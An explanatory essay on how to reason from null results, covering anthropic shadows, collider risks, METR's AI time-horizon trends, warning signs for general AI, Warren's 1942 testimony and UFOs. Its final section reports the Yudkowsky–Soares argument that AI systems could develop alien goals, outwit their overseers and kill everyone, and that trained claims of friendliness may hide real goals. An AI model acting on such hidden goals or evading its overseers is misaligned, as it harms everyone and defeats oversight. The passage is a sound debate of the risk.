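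Thomas argues that our position is more like that of the young people followed to age 100, because nobody checked that Earth had survived before placing us on it. To show this, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have looked across and found Earth dead, so she has no reason to correct for an anthropic shadow and can take Earth's record at face value. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about the history of both planets, and then they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's view of how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should agree with Jill.

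A defender of the shadow can reply that Jill was always going to exist and Jack was not. What follows from this depends on assumptions about self-locating belief, meaning belief about who, where and when you are:

- Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. More people survive on quiet planets, so this gives the 72 to 1 in favour of quiet.
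- You could instead reason as if you were a random member of the people who actually exist. If you count only those living on surviving planets at the end, this gives the 4 to 1 in favour of dangerous. If you also count Martians, or earlier generations on planets that later died, the answer changes.
- Thomas prefers to start from an ordinary rule about chance, that if you know a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident of heads. He thinks this should hold even if the result will affect how many people ever live. Applied to eruptions, the rule removes the shadow.

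The doomsday argument depends on the same assumptions. Suppose humanity will either die out soon or go on to have a billion times as many members. If you are a random human, you are a billion times as likely to be born this early if humanity dies out soon, so doom seems almost certain. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains that this effect cancels completely if you instead think of yourself as a random member of all the observers who *might* exist, because a long future contains a billion times as many people you could have been.

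Thomas's rule seems the most reasonable starting point, because without it you couldn't estimate a coin's bias until you knew how the tosses would affect the future population. But philosophers still disagree about self-locating belief, and some critics of the anthropic shadow are cautious too. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that also defends simply counting past catastrophes, calls its conclusion "extremely uncertain".

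The bound on natural extinction hardly depends on who is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried correcting it for the time early humans needed to become able to study their own past. If that step had a constant chance of happening each year, the correction is small no matter how long the step was expected to take. At most, it raises the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If extinction usually came quickly, the few species that became able to study their past would have had to do so quickly, and would find a short history behind them. Our long history is therefore still evidence that the natural extinction rate is low.

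The correction becomes serious only if the step takes a nearly fixed time. If humans always needed 200,000 years, then on this method their survival up to that point would be no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe. They also point out that humans would have been very unlikely to last 200,000 years at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000. The chance is about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million, which seems to be a slip), and the bound would fail only if an early start were even less likely than that. Thomas thinks they needed a correction only because they left out the evidence that humans survived long enough to become observers. When he includes that evidence, he gets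 the original bound.

### Evidence that did not depend on our survival

Another way to avoid the dispute is to study things whose destruction would not have prevented anyone from noticing it, such as other species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.8 extinctions per million years for each mammal species, or a chance of about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well within their bounds. For asteroids, astronomers can count the objects still in orbit instead of relying on craters on Earth.

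Some people have feared that particle colliders might create a black hole that would swallow Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked to other planets and stars for evidence of such disasters. If cosmic rays often set them off, some of the Sun's other planets should have collapsed during the last 4.6 billion years. None has, and astronomers also see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

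The survival of the stars can't help us estimate the risk of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it coming, so every observer will see the stars intact. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose vacuum decay destroys each region of space once every billion years on average. A region would then be about 60 times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as at 9.1 billion, so most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Combining this reasoning with estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out an average time between catastrophes of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence.

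In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the date Earth formed shows nothing about most catastrophes. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, and if the danger begins when a planet forms, late planets are as likely as early ones to survive long enough for observers to evolve. The argument works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped planets from forming later in the same place. Vacuum decay would do that, but black holes and strangelets would probably have drifted away. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use Earth's formation date mainly against vacuum decay. In Thomas's view, they did not need the date even for vacuum decay, because our region's survival for the universe's 13.7 billion years already gives a stronger limit of about 4.5 billion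 years with 95% confidence.

Tegmark and Bostrom then assumed that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, which put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion. Kent replied that the safety report they relied on supported a factor of only ten under its most cautious assumptions, and that nobody had shown the chance of those assumptions being right to be less than one in a trillion. His objection applies to any tiny estimate of risk, because we can't be more confident in the estimate than in the argument behind it.

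### Black holes and dead stars

Collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, might produce microscopic black holes if space has certain kinds of extra dimensions. Physicists expect these black holes to evaporate almost instantly, but Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined what would happen if they did not, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*.

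The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have struck Earth for billions of years with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ćirković and colleagues objected that this argument relies on Earth's own survival. Giddings and Mangano identified a different weakness. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, it would slow down and stop inside Earth, but a neutral one might fly straight through. One made at the LHC could be slow enough for Earth's gravity to trap it. Earth could therefore have survived many natural black holes without ever trapping one.

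White dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, are a better test because they could stop even neutral black holes. Astronomers know of some that have lasted a billion years or more, and if black holes had destroyed such stars, people on Earth would still have been here to notice their absence.

How fast a trapped black hole grew would depend on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. Giddings and Mangano divided the possibilities in two:

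1. If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it did any serious damage.
2. If the distance is greater than that, the black hole might grow faster. But at any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars that astronomers can see, so stable black holes of this kind cannot exist.

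The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left between them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth inside Earth and the slowest possible growth inside the stars, so most errors in their estimates should overstate the risk. They concluded that such black holes pose no significant risk.

As defined in the bear example, this null result had a high detection probability. If stable black holes could quickly destroy Earth, the dense stars should be gone, but they still exist. This evidence also answers the worry about selection effects, because it doesn't depend on what our own existence proves. But the method works only because collisions like the collider's have occurred in nature for billions of years. Advanced AI and engineered diseases have no such natural counterpart. The closest thing to independent evidence would come from another civilisation that had already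 built them, and nobody has found one.

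## When conditions change quickly

Advanced AI has no natural counterpart to study, so people often turn to the short record of existing AI. No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far. How reassuring this is depends on what people with rival views predicted for these years, and many who fear advanced AI did not expect a catastrophe yet.

### Hypotheses that agree about the past

If "never" and "in ten years" both predict that nothing will happen today, a quiet day favours neither. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the person who stayed in bed and never looked for tracks.

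Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem with a chicken in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds the chicken every day until he wrings its neck. Russell thought that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to the chicken.

Suppose a farmer has fed a chicken every morning for 200 days. Laplace's rule would give it a 99.5% chance of being fed tomorrow. But the farmer might want eggs and never kill it, he might be fattening it for Christmas, or he might kill on a whim, with a 1 in 100 chance each day. The 200 feedings were certain under either of the first two explanations, but had only a 13% chance under the third. Someone who began by thinking the three explanations equally likely should now give 47% to eggs, 47% to Christmas and 6% to the whim.

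The breakfasts are good evidence that the farmer isn't feeding the hen on a whim, but they don't show whether he is keeping her for eggs or to kill at Christmas, and fifty more wouldn't help. Looking for old hens in the yard would be more useful, since a farmer who kills his birds every Christmas won't have any.

Likewise, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far fits equally well with the view that AI will never cause one and the view that AI will cause one once it can outwit the people in charge of it. It is evidence mainly against a third view, that any widely used AI carries a large and constant risk.

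People can abuse this reasoning by moving the date each time it passes. If someone forecast in 2010 that a catastrophe would happen within ten years, and it didn't, moving the date to 2030 creates a new hypothesis that needs its own reasons. The failed forecast is also some evidence against the forecaster's judgement.

### Ten quiet years out of twenty

Time passing without an event is evidence against a hypothesis if, under that hypothesis, the event could have happened during that time. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some event will ever happen, and that if it does, it is equally likely to happen in any of the next 20 years. The chance that it happens in any given year is then 2.5%.

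Suppose a letter is equally likely to be in any of a desk's 40 drawers. Twenty drawers are locked and stand for "never", and you open one of the others each year. After you have opened ten empty drawers, 30 remain, ten of them unlocked. The chance that you will ever find the letter has dropped from a half to a third, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1 in 40 to 1 in 30, or 3.3%.

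| Quiet years so far | Chance that it ever happens | Chance that it happens next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

If an event has a starting probability *p*, spread evenly over *n* years, then after *i* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining years is *p*(*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *ip*), and the chance that it happens in the next year is *p*/(*n* − *ip*).

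Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested whether people understand how the odds change as a search keeps failing. They asked 61 students about either a letter with an 80% chance of being in an eight-drawer desk or a late-night bus that might have stopped running. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 33%, while the chance that it is in the last drawer rises from 10% to 33%. Only 12 students saw that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises, and nobody gave the right numbers.

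Many students kept one of the two figures fixed. One who never changed the overall chance wrote, "80%, and that's it!" Others left each drawer at 10%, so their overall chance fell to 70% after one empty drawer and to 10% after seven. The researchers devised the locked drawers to make the problem easier. With this help, a third of a new group of 54 students solved the desk problem, but none of them could then solve the same problem about the bus.

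In another of Falk and colleagues' examples, police search a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner. They are right to become more alert at each door even as they become less sure he is in the neighbourhood. Similarly, after ten quiet years, someone who fears a catastrophe can admit that it is less likely ever to happen and still worry more about next year.

The rise in next year's chance depends on the risk being spread evenly across the years. If the event instead has the same unknown chance every year, as in Davidson's semi-informative priors for AGI, each quiet year makes the next one look safer. If the danger is growing, quiet years are even weaker evidence against the event than in the table. Suppose the total is still 50%, but the event is twice as likely to fall in the second year as in the first, three times as likely in the third, and so on. Ten quiet years then lower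 the total only to 42%, while the chance for the next year rises from 0.24% to 3%.

### How long a null result lasts

A search can only find what was there at the time. This hardly matters for fossils, which stay where they are, but if a river has been rising all night, the fact that it was a metre below the top of its bank yesterday is weak evidence that it won't flood today.

Things that grow by doubling are easy to misjudge, because they spend most of their history far below any level that would worry people. Something at 1% of that level sounds remote, but it is less than seven doublings away. The time left is

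doubling time × log₂(level that matters / present level)

If the quantity doubles every seven months, 1% leaves almost four years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, 1% leaves two.

The time horizon of AI systems, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests them, has been growing in this way. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to the system's success rate as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another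 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A test in March 2025 would have correctly shown that the best models usually failed at a full day's programming, but that result was out of date well before the end of 2026.

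A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. If the trend held, models would reach that length in roughly nine and a half months, around September 2027.

The measurements are too imprecise to predict the month in which the time horizon will reach one working month. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the new figures had an error of that size, a horizon of one working month could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months away. Because growth is so fast, even a large error in the level changes the date by only a few months, and a change in the growth rate would affect it much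 more.

### What could break the trend

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been spending a growing share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This spending could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can't keep growing faster than the whole. If growth returned to METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, the working month would be about 18 months away instead of nine and a half.

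METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to bend, so the past data can't show which curve is right about 2028.

Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly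 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably came from crossing this easier range. The best models are now far beyond it, so the finding gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown, but each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress.

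Researchers are also running out of tasks long enough to show what models can't do. METR's older task set was unreliable above 16 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same for tasks that last a working month would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. The length of tasks that models can complete might double several times while researchers built such a test.

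### What the hours leave out

Even if a forecast of a month-long horizon proved correct, it would not mean that AI could do any task that takes a person a month. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also reports that AI does worse on messier tasks. AI's performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

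Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models efficiently because a computer can check the answers. Models have been weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful, though the models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

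The gap is wide on ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the gap stayed the same size, it would only delay the horizons that the extrapolations predict. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. This claim is more important but less certain, because four months is a short time to judge a trend and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses.

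The trend in time horizons is evidence about when certain abilities will arrive, but time horizons don't measure danger. A model that can do a month of programming might be perfectly obedient, and a much weaker one might help somebody make a weapon. The trend is still relevant to the risk because it makes the harmlessness of past models a poorer guide to future ones.

### Waiting for a sign

Some people would rather wait for a clear precursor than trust a trend line. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no clear precursor would come.

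Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave when an alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they won't look foolish. He expected many disputable signs that general AI was coming, but no signal that would let people respond without fear of embarrassment.

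Yudkowsky also argued that experts often can't tell whether a breakthrough is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky chose these predictions because they were wrong, so they have the same weakness as lists of failed doomsday predictions. He also cites better evidence, a survey in which 352 AI researchers were asked when machines would be able to replace people completely. Those asked about "occupations" gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years, and those asked about "tasks" gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Since a change of wording moved the answer by 77 years, the researchers probably had no real model of when it would happen.

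Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% in that time. They reached about 90% in 2019, so the forecast probably held, but only by a short time.

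The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about AI risk, was more hopeful about warnings. In 2020 he proposed several "canaries", named after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, instead of relying on people to set them up
- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors
- success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas

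Etzioni expected that after a canary collapsed there would be ample time to design off-switches and agree on limits before human-level AI arrived.

AI systems were already close to passing the Winograd test when he published the list, having scored about 90% the year before. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, although their operators limit where they go. AI systems do well on medical exams but still mostly advise doctors and patients. The first item on the list is probably the most relevant to general AI. METR's test-design task, which comes close to that item, suggests that AI systems have partly but not fully achieved it.

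Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for general AI, and so far he has been right. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that general AI was near. AI systems have since managed all of them, but few people took this to mean that general AI was near.

People can have good reason to discount a sign after it appears. Before a computer beat the world chess champion, many assumed that only a generally intelligent machine could do it, which would have made a win strong evidence that general AI was close. The machine that won in 1997 did so largely by searching through huge numbers of moves, and it could do nothing else. Knowing this, people could see that a win was almost as likely if general AI was decades away as if it was close, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about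 any early success, which usually means that the task had a simple solution. But someone who applies this reasoning to every sign after the fact will never accept one, so it is better to agree on the signs beforehand. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a way to do this, in which experts map the milestones on the way to some major development and how each depends on the others, then use the map to pick out early warnings.

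A sign that fails to appear works like any other null result. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of general AI within two years. You also think there is a 90% chance that AI would already be formulating its own research problems if general AI were that close, and a 20% chance if it were not. If AI isn't doing so, your estimate should fall from 20% to 3%. If you had expected the sign in only half the cases where general AI was close, your estimate should fall only to about 14%.

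Yudkowsky seems less right that a field looks the same from the inside until shortly before a breakthrough, because researchers can now measure some of the progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure was 27 hours, though it came from a new set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, her January guess looks better than her correction. That fits Yudkowsky's concession that people can sometimes make useful forecasts a year or two ahead.

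### How often technology jumps

Trends and canaries both give less warning if progress comes in leaps. The research group AI Impacts looked for leaps in 37 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and measured each leap by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Its 2020 update reported ten clear leaps of more than a century each, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, a new kind of superconductor and the atomic bomb. The bomb's gain in energy released per unit of weight equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosives.

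These numbers overstate how often technology jumps. AI Impacts looked at many of the trends because people had suggested them as examples of sudden change, and an invention can leap ahead on one measure while making ordinary progress on another. The first atomic bombs were extremely powerful for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Still, ten jumps of a century or more are too many for anyone to assume that a smooth trend will stay smooth.

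Some people may also foresee a jump that surprises everyone else. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and some soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Most other people learned of the bomb from the headlines about Hiroshima in August 1945. In July 1945, a well-informed member of the public could truthfully have said that they knew of no evidence for such a weapon. Their ignorance was poor evidence against its existence, because the people who knew about it were keeping it secret.

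### Earlier models proved harmless

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics often cite episodes like this to argue that people worried about each new generation of AI and each proved harmless, so there is no reason to listen to them about the next.

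Alexander replies by comparing the warnings to those of a doctor who keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. The doctor says at each step that it might be dangerous, and each time the patient is fine. It would be foolish to conclude that the patient can take any amount. He also mentions Fidel Castro, whose death people kept predicting too early. Those failed predictions were no reason to think that Castro would live forever, or even that he was less likely than other men his age to die the following year.

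The drawer example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI becomes catastrophic within the next ten generations, with 5% for each. After three harmless generations, the total should fall to 41%, and the chance for the next one should rise to 5.9%. You had given three harmless generations an 85% chance, so they do little to discredit your forecast. Someone who gave each of the three a 50% chance of catastrophe had left only a one in eight chance of this outcome, and now deserves much less trust. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on how confident the earlier warnings were. People often remember "this might be dangerous at some point" as "this one will be a disaster", which is much easier to refute.

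But Alexander's comparisons make his case look stronger than it is. Every man dies, and nearly every drug is poisonous at some dose, so in those examples there is almost no chance from the start that the harm never comes. Nobody knows that AI will eventually be dangerous. If the chance that it never will be starts at 50%, each harmless generation raises it a little, and after enough of them the worriers should give up, though his reply shows that three or four are not enough.

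The harmless generations may also have made the next one safer, because people who have spent years finding faults in weaker models will be better at controlling stronger ones. That experience helps most if trouble builds up gradually. Similarly, an old man who looks well is less likely to die this year than the average man his age, because the average includes people who are already ill, but looking well doesn't make him less likely to die in a road accident.

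GPT-2 wrote a few paragraphs at a time and couldn't act on anything, so its good record is almost no evidence of safety. Models that can do computer work that would take a person several days have had more opportunity to do harm, so their record is better evidence. But it is evidence about models with those abilities, and at the present rate of growth, the models in use a year from now will be able to do tasks about ten times as long.

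## Dangers that would leave no signs

A lack of incidents can be reassuring or uninformative, and some people have even treated it as a warning. In February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, a congressional committee came to San Francisco to ask what the government should do about people of Japanese descent on the West Coast. Many people were reassured that nobody had committed sabotage in California since the war began. But Earl Warren, the state's attorney general, called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" in *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*. It convinced him, perhaps more than any other fact, that the enemy had timed its sabotage for a later date, as it had timed Pearl Harbor. He agreed when the chairman remarked that saboteurs would be "fools to tip their hands now".

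People had looked for signs of disloyalty. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), neither the FBI nor the military had found evidence of spying or sabotage, and Warren dismissed this as immaterial. He had also asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about disloyal activity. None had, which he found "almost unbelievable", because many German and Italian residents had come forward with information.

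President Roosevelt had just signed an order that let the army remove people from the coast. The army then moved more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. The sabotage that Warren predicted never happened.

### Why a sign and its absence cannot both count

Yudkowsky discusses Warren's claim in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He accepts that a fifth column, a group of secret enemy supporters inside a country, might delay its sabotage. But an absence of sabotage would be even more likely if California had no fifth column. The months without sabotage were therefore evidence against a fifth column, though not proof.

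Yudkowsky relies on a general rule, which is easy to prove. Call the hypothesis *H* and the possible sign *E*. Before you look, there is some chance that you will see the sign and some chance that you won't. The cases in which *H* is true divide into those with the sign and those without it, so

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*)

Your present belief is therefore an average of the two beliefs you might end up with, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it. If seeing the sign would raise your belief, not seeing it must lower it, provided both outcomes are possible.

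Rearranging the equation shows how far each outcome should move you:

P(*E*) × [P(*H* given *E*) − P(*H*)] = P(not *E*) × [P(*H*) − P(*H* given not *E*)]

The possible rise in confidence, multiplied by its probability, equals the possible fall multiplied by its probability, so the two changes can differ greatly in size. If a sign is rare but would be convincing, its absence should be only slightly reassuring. Warren could consistently have said that an explosion at an aircraft factory would convince him and that a quiet month hardly reassured him, but he could not consistently have treated both as cause for alarm.

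### The price of predicting nothing

Warren might have defended the narrower claim that the absence of sabotage was evidence of a well-organised plot. Suppose you initially thought there was a 10% chance of a fifth column, split equally between a careless one, with a 90% chance of committing some sabotage by February, and a patient one that would certainly wait for an attack. Assume for simplicity that nobody else would commit sabotage.

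| | Starting probability | Chance of no sabotage by February | Probability after no sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless fifth column | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Patient fifth column | 5% | 100% | 5.2% |
| No fifth column | 90% | 100% | 94.2% |

Warren's claim is partly true, because the quiet makes a patient plot slightly more probable. If there is a fifth column, it is probably a patient one. But the quiet also lowers the chance that there is any fifth column from 10% to 5.8%. A patient plot becomes more probable only because a careless one has become less probable. The odds of a patient plot against no plot at all stay at 1 to 18 however long the quiet lasts.

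The quiet months could raise the probability of a patient plot more for someone who started out almost sure that the residents were disloyal. If that person initially gave a 90% probability to a careless fifth column, 5% to a patient one and 5% to none, the quiet months would raise the probability of a patient one from 5% to 26%. But to reason this way, Warren would have had to assume most of what he wanted to show.

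As with the owl at the cabin, no amount of silence can rule out a patient plot. But the starting probability of a plot also covers the versions that would have shown themselves, and silence makes those less likely. People often overlook this. They begin with 10% for a fifth column, see no sabotage, explain that the plotters must be patient, and still say 10%. In the example they should say less than 6%. If they had originally thought that only 10% of fifth columns would be so patient, they should say about 2.1%.

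The version in which the saboteurs are waiting may deserve even less than its share of the probability, because it also requires every member to follow orders, keep quiet and avoid the FBI. The group might still leave traces other than sabotage, such as messages, payments or hidden explosives, so investigators can test this version too.

Warren also had maps showing that Japanese residents farmed or owned land around airfields, power lines and aircraft factories, and he thought this was more than coincidence. When a congressman asked whether they might simply have been shrewd investors, Warren conceded that this "could be". The maps were a better argument than the absence of sabotage, since a plot might make this pattern of landholding more likely. But they were weak evidence if ordinary farming and investment explained the pattern nearly as well.

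### Would alien visitors let us see them?

Alien visitors could also be patient or careless about hiding. In a 2023 statement reprinted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that visitors able to cross interstellar space would not be careless. He had bet $150,000 against $1,000 that nobody would reveal within five years that past UFO sightings had a "worldview-shattering origin". He limited the bet to sightings before 19 July 2023 so that later craft built by secret AI projects would not count.

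At those odds, he breaks even if his chance of losing is 1 in 151, or about 0.7%. The bet shows that he thinks his chance of losing is lower than that. But the bet is on what people will discover, so someone who believed that aliens were here and perfectly hidden could comfortably have taken the same side.

His argument begins with technology. Known physics already allows surveillance devices about the size of bacteria, so visitors who wanted to watch us would have no need of large vehicles. He also expects anyone who crosses interstellar distances to be far more intelligent than humans. He then considers what they might want:

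- If they wanted to hide, they would succeed, and nobody would see them.
- If they wanted to help and didn't mind being seen, people would no longer die of cancer.
- If they wanted neither to help nor to hide, they would already have taken the Solar System apart for matter and energy.

None of these fits visitors who hide on arrival and then occasionally fly around in large craft. Yudkowsky admits "enormously wide uncertainty" about alien minds but thinks hardly any of the possibilities lead to that behaviour.

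The argument assumes that visitors would hold one of these aims rigidly. They might prefer to stay hidden but make exceptions, for instance to prevent a nuclear war that would spoil their study of us. They might show themselves briefly to see how we react, as biologists do with animals, or to gradually get us used to them. Large craft might also be able to do things that tiny ones can't. Visitors might leave the Solar System alone because they were hiding from other civilisations, or because they feared that distant colonies would turn against them.

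There is also a selection effect, because if aliens had taken the Solar System apart, nobody would be here to discuss them. Any visitors near Earth must therefore be the kind that leaves planets like ours alone. Our existence has already ruled out many of the alien minds in Yudkowsky's "supervast majority".

This correction is fair, but it helps the case for UFOs much less than it seems to. Suppose you started with a 9% chance that aliens would have come and consumed the Solar System, a 0.9% chance that they would have come and hidden perfectly, a 0.1% chance that they would have come and let us glimpse them, and a 90% chance that none would have come. Our existence rules out the first possibility. If aliens did come, the chance that they let us glimpse them is now 10%, up from 1%. But the odds of glimpsed visitors against no visitors are still 1 to 900, and the probability of glimpsed visitors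 is still only about 0.11%. As with the patient fifth column, the hypothesis has become more likely only relative to other versions of the same idea.

Believers in occasional glimpses also have to explain why the glimpses are never clear. The visitors would have to be careless enough for pilots to report them, but careful enough that nobody ever gets a conclusive recording, even as cameras improve. Some motives could produce this pattern, but few would, and pilots' mistakes and sensor errors produce it without any motive. Yudkowsky seems right that glimpsed visitors are less likely than his critics suggest. His argument does little against perfectly hidden ones, which are no less probable than they were before anyone looked.

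### Is the fear of AI unfalsifiable?

Yudkowsky has faced a similar complaint about his own views. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that AI systems built with anything like current training methods will develop goals very different from ours, and that these systems, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

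In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reply that a theory about current training methods should predict something about the systems those methods have already produced. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Yudkowsky set much the same standard in his essay on Warren: "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome you have zero knowledge".

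Barnett and colleagues think the evidence so far points towards safety. When they wrote, millions of people were using AI every day, often in situations its training had not covered, and rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Companies keep training a chatbot until it says it is friendly, so that statement is weak evidence about its goals.

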